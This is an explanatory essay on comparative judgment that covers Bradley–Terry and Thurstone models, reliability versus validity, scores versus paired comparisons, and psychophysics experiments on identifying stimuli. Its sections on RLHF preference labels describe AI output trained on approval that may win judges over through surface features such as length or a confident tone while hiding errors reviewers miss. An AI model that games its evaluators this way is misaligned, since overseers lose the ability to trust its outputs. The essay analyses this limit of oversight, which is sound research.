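# When comparative judgments stay reliable after evaluators can no longer grade outright

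## Grading, comparing and the meaning of reliability

In comparative judgment, a judge looks at two pieces of work and says which is better on some stated quality. Suppose a reader who has never studied calculus compares two students' written answers to a question about whether a function is continuous. One answer fills the page and has a neat diagram, and the other is four lines long. The reader could not give either answer a mark out of twenty, but picks the long one as showing the better understanding. That choice may be fairly informative, since students who understand a topic may also write more about it and lay it out better. If the long answer is fluent but wrong, choosing at random would have been better. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock gave pairs of this kind to nine social science postgraduates with no calculus background, whose choices were better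 than the researchers had predicted.

*Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Hamilton, 2021) traces the method's use in education to researchers who wanted to compare exams set in different years. Its largest use now is in schools, mostly for children's writing. AI developers also rely on it when they show people two outputs from a language model, ask which is better, and train models on the answers. Some of that output is too long, technical or unfamiliar for these people to check, which puts them in roughly the same position as the reader without calculus.

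The alternative is absolute judgment, in which a judge places one item on a scale by itself, as a teacher does with a mark or a customer with a star rating. Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study for the English exams regulator Ofqual, discuss the psychologist Donald Laming's argument that no judgment is absolute, because a marker always compares the script with a standard held in the mind. On this view both methods involve comparison, and comparative judgment replaces the remembered standard with a second item that the judge can see.

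People seem to find comparing two things easier than grading one. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) gives the example of weight. People's estimates of a single object's weight vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier, an observation behind the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. However, people can feel the weight of objects they lift, whereas a reader who doesn't know calculus has no similar sense of whether an argument about continuity is correct, and seeing a second argument beside the first doesn't provide one.

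### From choices to scores

A single choice carries little information, so researchers collect many, usually from several judges, and fit a statistical model to them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every item a score. If item A has score a and item B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 0.5. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73, so judges should pick A in roughly three comparisons out of four. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In practice only the choices are known, so a computer adjusts the scores until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

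Judges don't need to compare every pair. A hundred scripts make 4,950 possible pairs, but Jones and Davies cite a common guideline of ten comparisons per script, or 1,000 in all. Each item's score has a standard error, which depends on how many comparisons the item was in and how close they were. Close comparisons reduce the error more because their outcomes are harder to predict and therefore more informative. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) across the item's comparisons, where p is the probability that the item wins. An even comparison adds 0.25 to the sum, while one the item should win 91% of the time adds 0.08. Twenty even comparisons therefore give a standard error of about 0.45, and twenty of the lopsided ones give about 0.78.

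The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. The scores therefore place items relative to each other but don't measure whether any of them is good. The best of a hundred wrong answers still gets the highest score. Exam researchers address this by anchoring, which works only if somebody was able to grade the anchors. They mix these scripts with known grades into the pool and infer the other scripts' grades from their position.

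The formula also has no term for the quality the researcher meant to measure. A score summarises whatever led the judges to choose as they did. If they chose by length, the model will fit well, but the scores will measure length.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a result would be the same with other judges or on another occasion. Researchers who use comparisons mostly report it in one of two ways.

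Scale separation reliability (SSR) is the estimated share of the variance in the scores that is not measurement error:

SSR = (variance of the scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of the scores

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, which Jones and Davies describe as typical, and every item has the standard error of 0.78 worked out above. The variance is 6.25 and the squared error is 0.61, which gives an SSR of 0.90. SSR rises when judges make more comparisons or when the items lie further apart.

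To measure split-half reliability, researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups, fit the Bradley–Terry model to each group's choices separately, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because a single split may be unrepresentative, they repeat this a hundred times or more and take the median or mean correlation. The result indicates whether another group of similar judges would have produced much the same scale. It errs on the low side because each half has only half the comparisons.

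SSR and split-half reliability can diverge. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both for 101 sets of comparisons and found a median SSR of .91 and a median split-half reliability of .79. Much of that gap may come from splitting the data in half. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction that turns a split-half figure r into 2r/(1 + r), raises .79 to .88, although its rationale does not strictly apply to comparisons. Halving does not explain the most extreme case in the collection, in which nine novice judges produced an SSR of .76 and a split-half reliability of .26, because the correction raises .26 only to .41. Kinnear and colleagues point to the small number of judges and to the measure's sensitivity to differences of opinion among them. The SSR in this case passes the usual threshold of .7 but not the .8 that Kinnear and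 colleagues recommend.

How the researcher selects the pairs also affects SSR. Adaptive systems use earlier results to match items of similar standing, which reduces the number of comparisons needed. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that this can push SSR above 0.8 even when judges choose at random. An SSR from an adaptive study is therefore weak evidence even that the judges agreed. Readers also cannot compare SSR with the agreement figures that exam boards publish for individual markers. As Holmes and colleagues note, the comparison method pools all the judges into one scale, so there are no separate rank orders to check against each other.

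Validity is how far the result reflects the quality it is meant to measure. In Hamilton's example, assessors who counted the words in each answer would produce highly reliable results but an invalid measure of quality. The same problem can arise in a comparison exercise if twenty judges, asked which of two explanations shows the better understanding, all pick the longer one. Any ten of them will agree almost perfectly with the other ten, so the split-half reliability will be close to 1. If the students who understood less wrote more, the scale will rank students in reverse order of understanding, and neither reliability figure will show the error.

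Textbooks describe SSR as the proportion of "true" variance in the scores. This wording can mislead, because the true score here is the one an item would get if there were no measurement error but the judges still chose as they do. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) tested several interpretations of SSR on 26 groups of judges. SSR was close to the correlation between two halves of a panel. They also tested whether it could stand for a correlation with the truth, and got mixed results. But they had to use the whole panel's scores as the truth, so even clearer results would have shown only how well half the judges predict the scores of all of them.

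Evidence of validity has to come from outside the comparisons, and it is sometimes quite good. Jones and Davies cite a study in which students' mathematical explanations were scored from judges' comparisons. The students' mathematics grades predicted those scores, while their English grades did not, which suggests the judges were rewarding mathematics rather than good prose. This check was possible only because the students already had mathematics grades.

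### Preference labels and what they train

In AI development, a preference label records which of two outputs a judge preferred, and an annotator is a judge employed to produce these labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a judge would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly.

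The middle step is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a neural network supplying the scores. For each label, training penalises the network by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred output 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. After many thousands of labels, the network can score outputs that no annotator has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device, since its score reflects whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using. If they favoured longer responses, the language model learns to write longer ones.

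Preference labels are now one of several training signals. Where a program can check an answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, developers can reward correct answers directly. Comparisons still cover a large share of the work that no program can check, some of which is hard for people to check as well. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. People can tell at a glance whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule. It is harder to judge what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a model that does not exist yet.

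Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI output may be harder to assess than comparable human work. An AI system may make mistakes that reviewers do not look for because no person would make them. It may use arguments that no reviewer can follow. Training on approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice while leaving the ones they miss. They conclude that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks where these problems arise. Their argument concerns AI safety research, where an error may surface only after a dangerous system is in use, but the point about approval applies to any output that looks better to a judge than it is.

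### When the judge cannot grade

A judge comparing two such outputs may be able to grade each of them unaided. The comparison is then a convenience, and anyone who doubts it can ask for the grades. In other cases, the judge cannot grade the outputs but can recognise the better one. For example, an engineer who cannot tell how good either of two database designs is may still see that one of them loses records when the power fails. In the remaining cases, the judge can do neither and answers only because the task requires an answer.

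Which of these situations applies depends on both the judge and the pair. The same annotator may recognise the better output in one pair and be unable to do so in the next, a few minutes later. The scores do not show whether annotators were able to judge a pair. When a panel splits evenly, the two items may be equally good, or the difference may be too hard for anyone on the panel to detect.

People sometimes state preferences they don't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. Some of that spread probably reflects people using the scale differently, a possibility the paper acknowledges. Its main explanation is that annotators often have no real preference between, say, two routine greetings, and rate them because they were asked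 to. The paper suggests asking the same question twice and varying the order of the items.

Another remedy is to let judges decline. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". This must help to some extent, since a forced choice records a vote even when the judge doesn't know. But those annotators had a reference answer and could mostly grade. A judge without one has to notice when they can't tell which answer is better, and a reader who prefers the neater page of calculus may sincerely believe that neatness shows understanding.

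Asking judges the same question twice exposes those who are guessing at random, because they pick the same item only about half the time. Scores from two halves of a panel of guessers also hardly correlate. Neither check exposes judges who rely on a surface feature that they can see without understanding the content, such as length, layout or a confident tone. These judges repeat their choices and agree with one another, perhaps more than experts do, since experts weigh several qualities and can reasonably differ over them. Low reliability is therefore a warning that judges may be unable to recognise the better item, but judges can be highly reliable without recognising it. Testing them directly requires pairs for which somebody already knows the right answer, and nobody knows it for the outputs that matter most here.

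## Theory: which errors a comparison removes and which it keeps

Comparing two items removes the effect of a judge's harshness. Random errors average out if researchers collect enough judgments. But if the judges share a liking for the wrong feature, that bias stays in the result however many judgments there are. The mathematics behind this starts with Thurstone's law.

### Thurstone's law

Someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions may not always pick the same one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that the impression a specimen makes varies, so that it looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others. The judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. A specimen's most common impression gives its position on the scale, and the standard deviation of its impressions measures how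 ambiguous it is.

Let the two items have positions s1 and s2 and standard deviations σ1 and σ2, and let r be the correlation between their impressions within a single comparison. The difference between the impressions has mean s1 − s2 and variance σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2. The judge picks item 1 when the difference is positive, so

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((s1 − s2) / √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2))

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Thurstone wrote the equation in its inverse form, which gives the distance between two items from the proportion of judgments each won.

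Nobody can solve the general equation if every pair has its own r, because each new pair then adds an unknown. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V is the simplest:

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((s1 − s2) / (σ√2))

If σ is 1 and the items are 1 apart, the probability of ordering them correctly is Φ(0.71), or 76%. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) shows that, after rescaling, this model's curve is almost the same as the Bradley–Terry model's.

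Case V assumes that impressions follow a normal distribution, that the impression of one item does not affect the impression of the other, and that all items are equally ambiguous. When the choices come from a group, it also assumes that impressions are normally distributed across people. Thurstone considered this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a specimen. He recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but Bramley remarks that it seems to be the version Thurstone used most.

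The assumption of equal ambiguity can fail when one item is unusual. Thurstone's companion paper, *Psychophysical Analysis*, gives the example of beautiful handwriting in a foreign language. Suppose two items are 1 unit apart, and their impressions have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Evaluators then pick the better item only 62% of the time. A researcher who assumed that both standard deviations were 1 would put the items 0.45 units apart, less than half the true distance. Work of an unfamiliar kind may well be ambiguous in this way.

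Thurstone's law concerns how things look to people, and he called the result "a scale of appearances or impressions". He proposed testing the scale's internal consistency by checking that the distance between two specimens comes out the same whichever third specimen the researcher measures them against, a test that judges who chose by length could pass.

The law also does not show that comparing is better than grading. A marker who wrote down each impression as a number would put the two items in the same order as a judge who compared them, and the numbers would also record how far apart the items seemed. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) complain that advocates of the method cite Thurstone and Laming for the claim that people are better at comparing, but rarely present the evidence. They point out that Laming said all judgments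 are comparisons but added that these are "little better than ordinal". Thurstone's specimens also took only moments to judge. Kelly and colleagues quote Bramley's concern that judges who must remember one long script while reading another may fall back on an internal standard, which comparing was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why severity cancels

Severity is a judge's tendency to mark low or high, whatever the item. In an example from Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, a severe judge thinks two pieces of work both deserve a B. A lenient judge might give both an A, but the judges could still agree about which is better.

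Bramley sets out the algebra, following a 1978 paper by David Andrich. Let F be the judge's severity, negative for a harsh judge and positive for a lenient one, and let e be random noise. The judge's impressions of items A and B are

sA + F + eA and sB + F + eB

and the difference between them is sA − sB + eA − eB, which does not contain F. The cancellation comes from the design of the exercise and would happen whatever statistical model the researcher used afterwards.

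Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, severity varies between judges with a standard deviation of 1, and A is truly better than B by 1. If different markers grade the two items, the difference between the marks includes two noise terms and two severity terms. Its variance is therefore 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so A gets the higher mark with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If one judge compares the items, the judge's severity cancels, the standard deviation falls to √2, and the probability of choosing A rises to 76%.

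Marks from a single marker also reach 76%, because that marker's severity affects both marks equally. The gain therefore comes from having the same person judge both items. A comparison ensures this, but an exam board that divides thousands of scripts among its markers cannot arrange it for every pair. The gain is larger when markers differ more in severity. With a severity spread of 2, marks from different markers are right only 62% of the time. With a spread of 0.5, they are right 74% of the time, so comparing adds little.

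Thurstone's general equation uses the term r for the correlation between a judge's errors on the two items. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive and the choice more consistent. Contrast can make r negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. He thought this effect was slight for complex items such as handwriting, and set r to zero.

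Markers can differ in more than severity. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of a moderate reviewer whose marks of 0.2 and 0.3 are equivalent to an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. Such differences don't affect a comparison, because they change the marks without changing either reviewer's order. Correcting the marks afterwards is harder. The paper quotes John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who found that adjusting for reviewers was "significantly harmful".

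Wang and Shah proved that a reviewer's scores can be useful beyond their order, even without assumptions about how people use the scale, though many researchers have concluded otherwise. In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Nobody has seen both items, so there is no order to use, and an estimate based on order alone is no better than chance. Their method usually picks the item with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger.

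Suppose one reviewer reports the true values, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other adds 0.5 to everything. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, which is the right order with a gap of 0.6. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, which is the wrong order, but the gap is only 0.4. A method that trusts large gaps more than small ones is right about 52% of the time here, using one of the weightings Wang and Shah suggest. The advantage is small, but it exists however the reviewers use the scale, as long as each reviewer always gives a better item a higher score. Wang and Shah limit the result to careful work such as peer review, because people who rush through small online tasks may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

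Whether a judge's severity cancels out also depends on the criteria judges use. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, say that individual bias is unimportant as long as judges can perceive differences in quality "based on a set of shared criteria". Bramley adds that the features influencing the judges must relate in the right way to what the exam was designed to assess.

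### When scores beat comparisons

Comparisons might also be preferable if people's choices were less noisy than their scores. But a score from 0 to 100 can carry much more information than a choice between two items, so the reduction in noise would have to make up for the lost information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) worked out this tradeoff in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*

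They assume that each of d items has a true quality between −B and B. A score is the true quality plus noise with standard deviation σc. A choice depends on whether the true difference between two items, plus noise with standard deviation σo, is positive. All the noise is normal, independent and zero on average, and there is no term for severity. People make n judgments, spread evenly over the items or pairs. The measure of error is the average squared error per item, for the least favourable set of qualities and the best possible method of estimation. For scores it is

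σc² × d/n

and for comparisons it lies between

0.0008κ × σo² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σo² × d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)).

All three expressions contain d/n. Once n is large enough, doubling the number of judgments halves the error with scores and both limits on the error with comparisons. The choice between the methods therefore depends on the two noise levels and the range of quality, not on the number of items or judgments. Comparisons are certain to have the lower error if σc² is greater than 5σo²/κ², and scores are certain to have the lower error if σc² is less than 0.0008κσo².

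Those conditions leave a wide gap. If B and σo are both 1, comparisons are certain to do better only when scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scores are certain to do better only when they are less than about 1/240 as noisy as comparisons. Real tasks will almost always fall in between. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a fuller treatment by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), left the exact boundary for later work.

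A simpler calculation roughly locates the threshold. When the items are nearly equal in quality and there are many judgments, the error from comparisons is about (π/4) × σo² × d/n, so comparisons are more accurate than scores if σo is less than 1.13 times σc. Suppose a judge compares two items by forming an impression of each and picking the higher. If each impression is as noisy as a marker's score, σo is √2, or 1.41, times σc, and scores are more accurate. For comparisons to be more accurate, seeing the items side by side would have to make each impression about 20% less noisy. The requirement is stricter for items further apart in quality, because a comparison provides less information when its result is easy to predict.

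Differences in severity between markers can make comparisons better than scores again. They do so with the severity and noise used earlier, where a score from a randomly chosen marker has a total standard deviation of 1.41, the same as a comparison. But if each comparison takes as long as two scores, scores are better.

Shah and colleagues measured the noise in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned to give numbers or make comparisons. To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. According to the 2015 figures, which revise some of the earlier ones, workers who compared the areas of circles were wrong 6% of the time, against 17% for those who estimated them. The error rates were 20% and 29% for the pitch of piano notes, and 17% and 20% for distances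 between American cities. Advertising taglines had no right answer, so the researchers measured disagreement instead, which was slightly higher for comparisons (44% against 42%). In every experiment, comparisons were quicker, taking between 44% and 73% of the time needed to give numbers.

In one task, workers were poor at grading paragraphs, and comparing them barely helped. Workers who had to say which of two paragraphs contained more misspelled words were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who counted the errors were wrong 42% of the time.

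The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time to estimate a value for every item. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference is well within the margin of error. Comparisons gave the better rank order in all three tasks. Someone who needs only a ranking therefore has more reason to use comparisons than someone who needs to know how far apart the items are.

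To choose between the methods, Shah and colleagues advise trying both on a few items with known true values and seeing which is noisier, but that isn't possible for work that nobody can grade.

Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report that most published findings favour comparisons, and that Wang and Shah's is the only contrary result they know of. They combine the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose position the model estimates along with the others. In their simulations, the mixture beat either method alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system concentrated its comparisons on those items. Ratings sorted the items roughly with little effort, and comparisons separated the ones at the top.

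### Errors that the judges share

The noise in Shah and colleagues' model averages to zero, so more judgments always help. An attraction to the wrong feature behaves differently. Suppose that a judge's impression of an item is

w × quality + v × surface feature + F + e

where w and v are the weights the judge gives to each. Quality and the surface feature, which might be length, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the items, and their correlation is ρ. When the judge compares two items, F cancels as before. The term v × surface feature does not, because it belongs to the item, and the longer answer keeps its advantage whoever judges it.

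If every judge has the same weights, then as judgments accumulate the noise averages out, and each item's score settles at w × quality + v × surface feature. The covariance of that score with quality is w + vρ, and its variance is w² + v² + 2wvρ. The correlation between the final ranking scale and true quality is therefore

(w + vρ) / √(w² + v² + 2wvρ)

The table gives some values for v = 1. The last column shows how many randomly chosen pairs the final scale would order correctly if quality and the feature were normally distributed.

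| What the judges respond to | w | ρ | Correlation with quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and the feature equally | 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Mostly the feature | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 71% |
| Only the feature | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Mostly the feature, which is unrelated to quality | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 58% |

These results assume unlimited judgments, so hiring more judges of the same kind can't improve them. Reliability can approach 1 in every case, and it is a poor guide to how well the judgments track quality even with a realistic number of them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each item appears in twenty comparisons with randomly chosen opponents, reliability is about 0.85 for the judges in the second row and 0.83 for those in the last, while the correlation with quality falls from 0.62 to 0.24.

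Judges who see only the surface feature still order 65% of pairs correctly when ρ is 0.45. They do better than judges who can detect some quality but are comparing items where the feature is unrelated to it. A panel may therefore succeed more because of the items than because of the judges' ability, and a good result on one set of items may not carry over to another. A negative ρ can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of students who understood less but wrote more. With w = 0.25 and ρ = −0.45, the correlation between judgments and quality is −0.22. Training AI output to win judges' approval could lower ρ, since it rewards the surface feature whether or not the output is good.

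Kelly and colleagues describe a similar result with real judges, from a 2015 study by McMahon and Jones. School students and teachers separately compared answers about a chemistry experiment. The students prioritized recalling facts, while the teachers prioritized scientific explanation. Reliability was .893 for the students and .874 for the teachers. Kelly and colleagues think the teachers' view should clearly count for more in this case, but the reliability figures give no reason to prefer it.

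The calculation assumes that all the judges have the same weights. If some prefer long answers and others short ones, their preferences partly cancel when researchers pool the choices, and the result depends roughly on the average weight given to length. These judges would agree with each other less than judges who all prefer long answers, but their ranking could be more accurate. Adding different kinds of judges therefore helps only if they make different mistakes.

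Shared errors affect marks too, because the surface feature raises an evaluator's impression of an answer as much when it is marked alone as when it is compared with another. Which method is affected more depends on whether w and v differ between marking and comparing. A marking scheme, which comparative judgment usually lacks, may reduce v by telling markers what deserves credit. A second answer on the page could raise w by making a mistake in the first easier to notice, or it could merely draw attention to the difference in length.

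## Laboratory experiments on comparing and identifying stimuli

Comparisons have an advantage over scores if people are much less noisy when comparing than when scoring. Psychologists have measured this for simple stimuli such as tones, weights and lines, using two tasks. In a discrimination task, a listener hears two tones in quick succession and says which is higher. In absolute identification, the listener learns a number for each of several tones, then hears them one at a time in random order and gives the number of each. Absolute identification resembles grading because the listener can compare each tone only with what they remember. In both tasks the experimenter knows the right answer.

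People are far better at telling stimuli apart than at identifying them. Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, estimates that there are about 2,000 distinguishable steps in pitch between 100 and 8,000 Hz. One step is a difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time when they hear the two tones as a pair. But when Irwin Pollack asked listeners to name tones from this range in 1952, they could reliably identify only about five.

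Pollack used between 2 and 14 tones, all at 85 decibels. Each tone lasted 2.5 seconds. The listener identified it by number, Pollack gave the correct number, and the next tone came about 25 seconds later. Listeners made no mistakes with two, three or four tones. Errors appeared with five tones and increased quickly as he added more.

### Measuring the limit in bits

The percentage of correct answers is a poor way to compare these results. Naming one of 14 tones is harder than naming one of four, and an answer that is wrong by one place still shows roughly which tone the listener heard. Researchers therefore measure how much information the answers carry about the stimuli. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely alternatives, two bits between four, and three bits between eight. Let p(i, j) be the proportion of trials on which the experimenter presented stimulus i and the listener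 answered j, and let p(i) and p(j) be the overall proportions of that stimulus and that answer. Then

information = Σ p(i, j) × log₂[ p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of stimulus and answer.

Suppose a listener hears one of eight tones and always knows which pair it belongs to (1 or 2, 3 or 4, and so on) but guesses within the pair. Half the answers are wrong. Sixteen combinations of tone and answer occur, each with probability 1/16. If the answers had nothing to do with the tones, each combination would have probability 1/64. The ratio is 4, so the information is 2 bits, the same as if the listener named four tones perfectly. In general, raising 2 to the power of the number of bits gives the equivalent number of perfectly identified categories.

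Pollack's listeners reached a limit of 2.3 bits, or 4.9 categories. George Miller reviewed such results in 1956 and concluded that the limit was similar for most sensory qualities. The table shows some of the figures Laming collected from Miller and others.

| What people identified | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.7 | 3.2 |
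| Loudness of a tone | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Area of a circle | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Length of a line (long exposure) | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Hue | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Angle of a line | 4.5 | 22.6 |

Laming puts the general limit at five, although his figures for circles and lines are higher. He attributes the largest values to natural reference points, such as the vertical and horizontal for angles. He suggests that observers could place the pointer in about five positions relative to each of the two scale marks beside it. Those observers did no better with 20 or 50 possible positions than with 10, though people can detect a change of less than 1% in the distance between hanging threads.

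*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reports that people's estimates of a stimulus are typically about a hundred times as variable as their discriminations. For tones close together, this advantage is much larger than comparisons need to beat scores. However, this case may be unusually favourable, since Shah and colleagues' online workers gained much less from comparing piano notes.

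### Spacing, position and order

In experiments with tones, moving the stimuli further apart made them easier to identify only up to a point. In Thurstone's model, wider gaps should help because they leave less overlap between the impressions of neighbouring tones. Braida and Durlach tested this in 1972 with three listeners and ten levels of loudness, using gaps from 0.25 to 6 decibels. Performance improved over the three narrowest spacings and then levelled off. In a later experiment on pitch, widening the range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz made almost no difference.

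Laming concludes that Thurstone's model fails for absolute identification. Durlach and Braida kept a version of the model by assuming that some of the noise grows in proportion to the range of the stimuli. This assumption fits the results, but Stewart and colleagues object that it was introduced without a psychological justification.

People name the stimuli at the ends of a range more accurately than those in the middle. This is partly because a listener can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one, but can mistake a middle tone for a higher or a lower one. Correcting for this removes much of the difference in accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the size of the set. In a 1995 experiment by Lacouture and Marley, people could tell two middle stimuli apart almost perfectly when there were no others, but often misidentified them when they were part of a larger set. A wrong label is therefore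 poor evidence that someone cannot perceive a difference.

Answers also depend on what came before. In 1968, Holland and Lockhead had three listeners identify ten levels of loudness and told them the right answer each time. On average, the next answer was too high after a loud tone and too low after a quiet one, an effect called assimilation. Tones from two to about five trials earlier had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Some of the effect of these earlier tones may be indirect, with each trial affecting only the next. When Jesteadt and colleagues analysed about 1,620 loudness estimates from each of four listeners in 1977, including trials before the immediately preceding one barely improved their predictions of the current estimate.

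Assimilation can occur even when there is nothing to perceive. In 1971, Ward and Lockhead ran an identification experiment without presenting any stimuli, so people could only guess. The guesses still shifted towards the number the experimenters had just given as the correct answer.

People may identify a stimulus by comparing it with the previous one, or they may judge it absolutely and be biased by the previous one. An experiment by Stewart and Chater in 2003 favours comparison. People identified eight levels of loudness, each presented at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed between trials, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and accuracy fell. Accuracy should have improved if that influence were only a bias, so the listeners seem to have been using the previous sound to identify the current one.

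### Identification as comparison

Laming argues that people judge each stimulus relative to the one before. In his model, they can say only whether it is much less, less, equal, more or much more. Five equally likely answers carry log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits, which is close to the limit for identifying pitches. As support, he cites a 1928 experiment by Wever and Zener on lifted weights. In the usual procedure, people lifted a standard weight and then a second one to compare with it. Wever and Zener left out the standard and got about the same precision with half as many lifts, presumably because people used the earlier weights as a standard. The result also shows that giving a judge a second item to compare doesn't always add precision.

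Lockhead (2004), in *Absolute Judgments Are Relative*, argues that the limit is not on the number of categories. In an experiment he describes, people identified three tones that differed in loudness. Two of the tones were the same in every condition, while the loudness of the third varied. The further the third tone was from the other two, the more often people confused those two, even though three tones is well below any proposed limit. Lockhead proposes that people compare each tone with their memory of what preceded it, and that comparisons across large differences are less precise. Spacing stimuli further apart makes neighbours easier to distinguish but also increases the differences between successive stimuli, and the two effects eventually cancel.

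Lockhead also asked four people to estimate the loudness of tones 200 times and then, without warning, to say how many different tones they had heard. There were six, but the guesses ranged from 62 to 100. He takes this as evidence that people hear each tone in relation to earlier ones, so that the same tone seems different on different trials. But the participants could use any number to estimate loudness, so they may partly have been remembering the variety of their own estimates.

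Stewart and colleagues developed the idea into a mathematical model. They assume that listeners make no use of lasting memories of how each tone sounds. A listener senses the difference between the current tone and the last one, converts it into a number of places on the answer scale, and adds this to the correct answer for the last tone. Traces of earlier differences contaminate the current one. If the tones are evenly spaced and only the most recent earlier difference leaks in, with weight α, the answer before noise is

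last + (current − last) + α × (last − one before)

= current + α × (last − one before)

where each word stands for the correct number of that tone. A higher last tone raises the answer, which is assimilation, and a higher tone before that lowers it, which is contrast. Suppose α is 0.2, which is within the range that fits real data. If the listener hears tone 9, then tone 4, then tone 8, the last answer will be 8 + 0.2 × (4 − 9), or 7.

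In the model, the noise arises in converting what was heard into an answer, not in hearing the tone, and it grows with the number of answers still possible. If the last tone was number 4 of ten and the next one sounds higher, six answers remain. If the last tone was number 6, only four remain, so the answer will be more precise. Spacing the tones further apart doesn't reduce this noise, but adding tones increases it. The model therefore accounts for both the limit and the sequence effects. It also predicts the advantage of end stimuli, although it underestimates how well people tell the two lowest or the two highest apart.

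### Evidence for lasting memories

Some results suggest that people do remember the stimuli themselves. Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from day to day and found that judgments were biased towards the previous day's numbering, so people must have remembered something about the actual loudness overnight. Stewart and colleagues accept this, but suggest that such memories are too imprecise to support identification, or that people don't use them.

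Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the relative model does not predict how long people take to answer. They had also found that accuracy rises after large jumps between stimuli. The model seemed able to predict this rise only by fitting other results worse. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model predicts the rise when researchers fit it to individual trials, but conceded that the predicted rise is too small.

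When stimuli are unevenly spaced, someone who knows only how much a tone has risen cannot work out its number without knowing how large the gaps are at that point in the range. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, conceded that people need long-term knowledge here, but argued that it could be knowledge of the differences between stimuli, without a stored link between each magnitude and its label.

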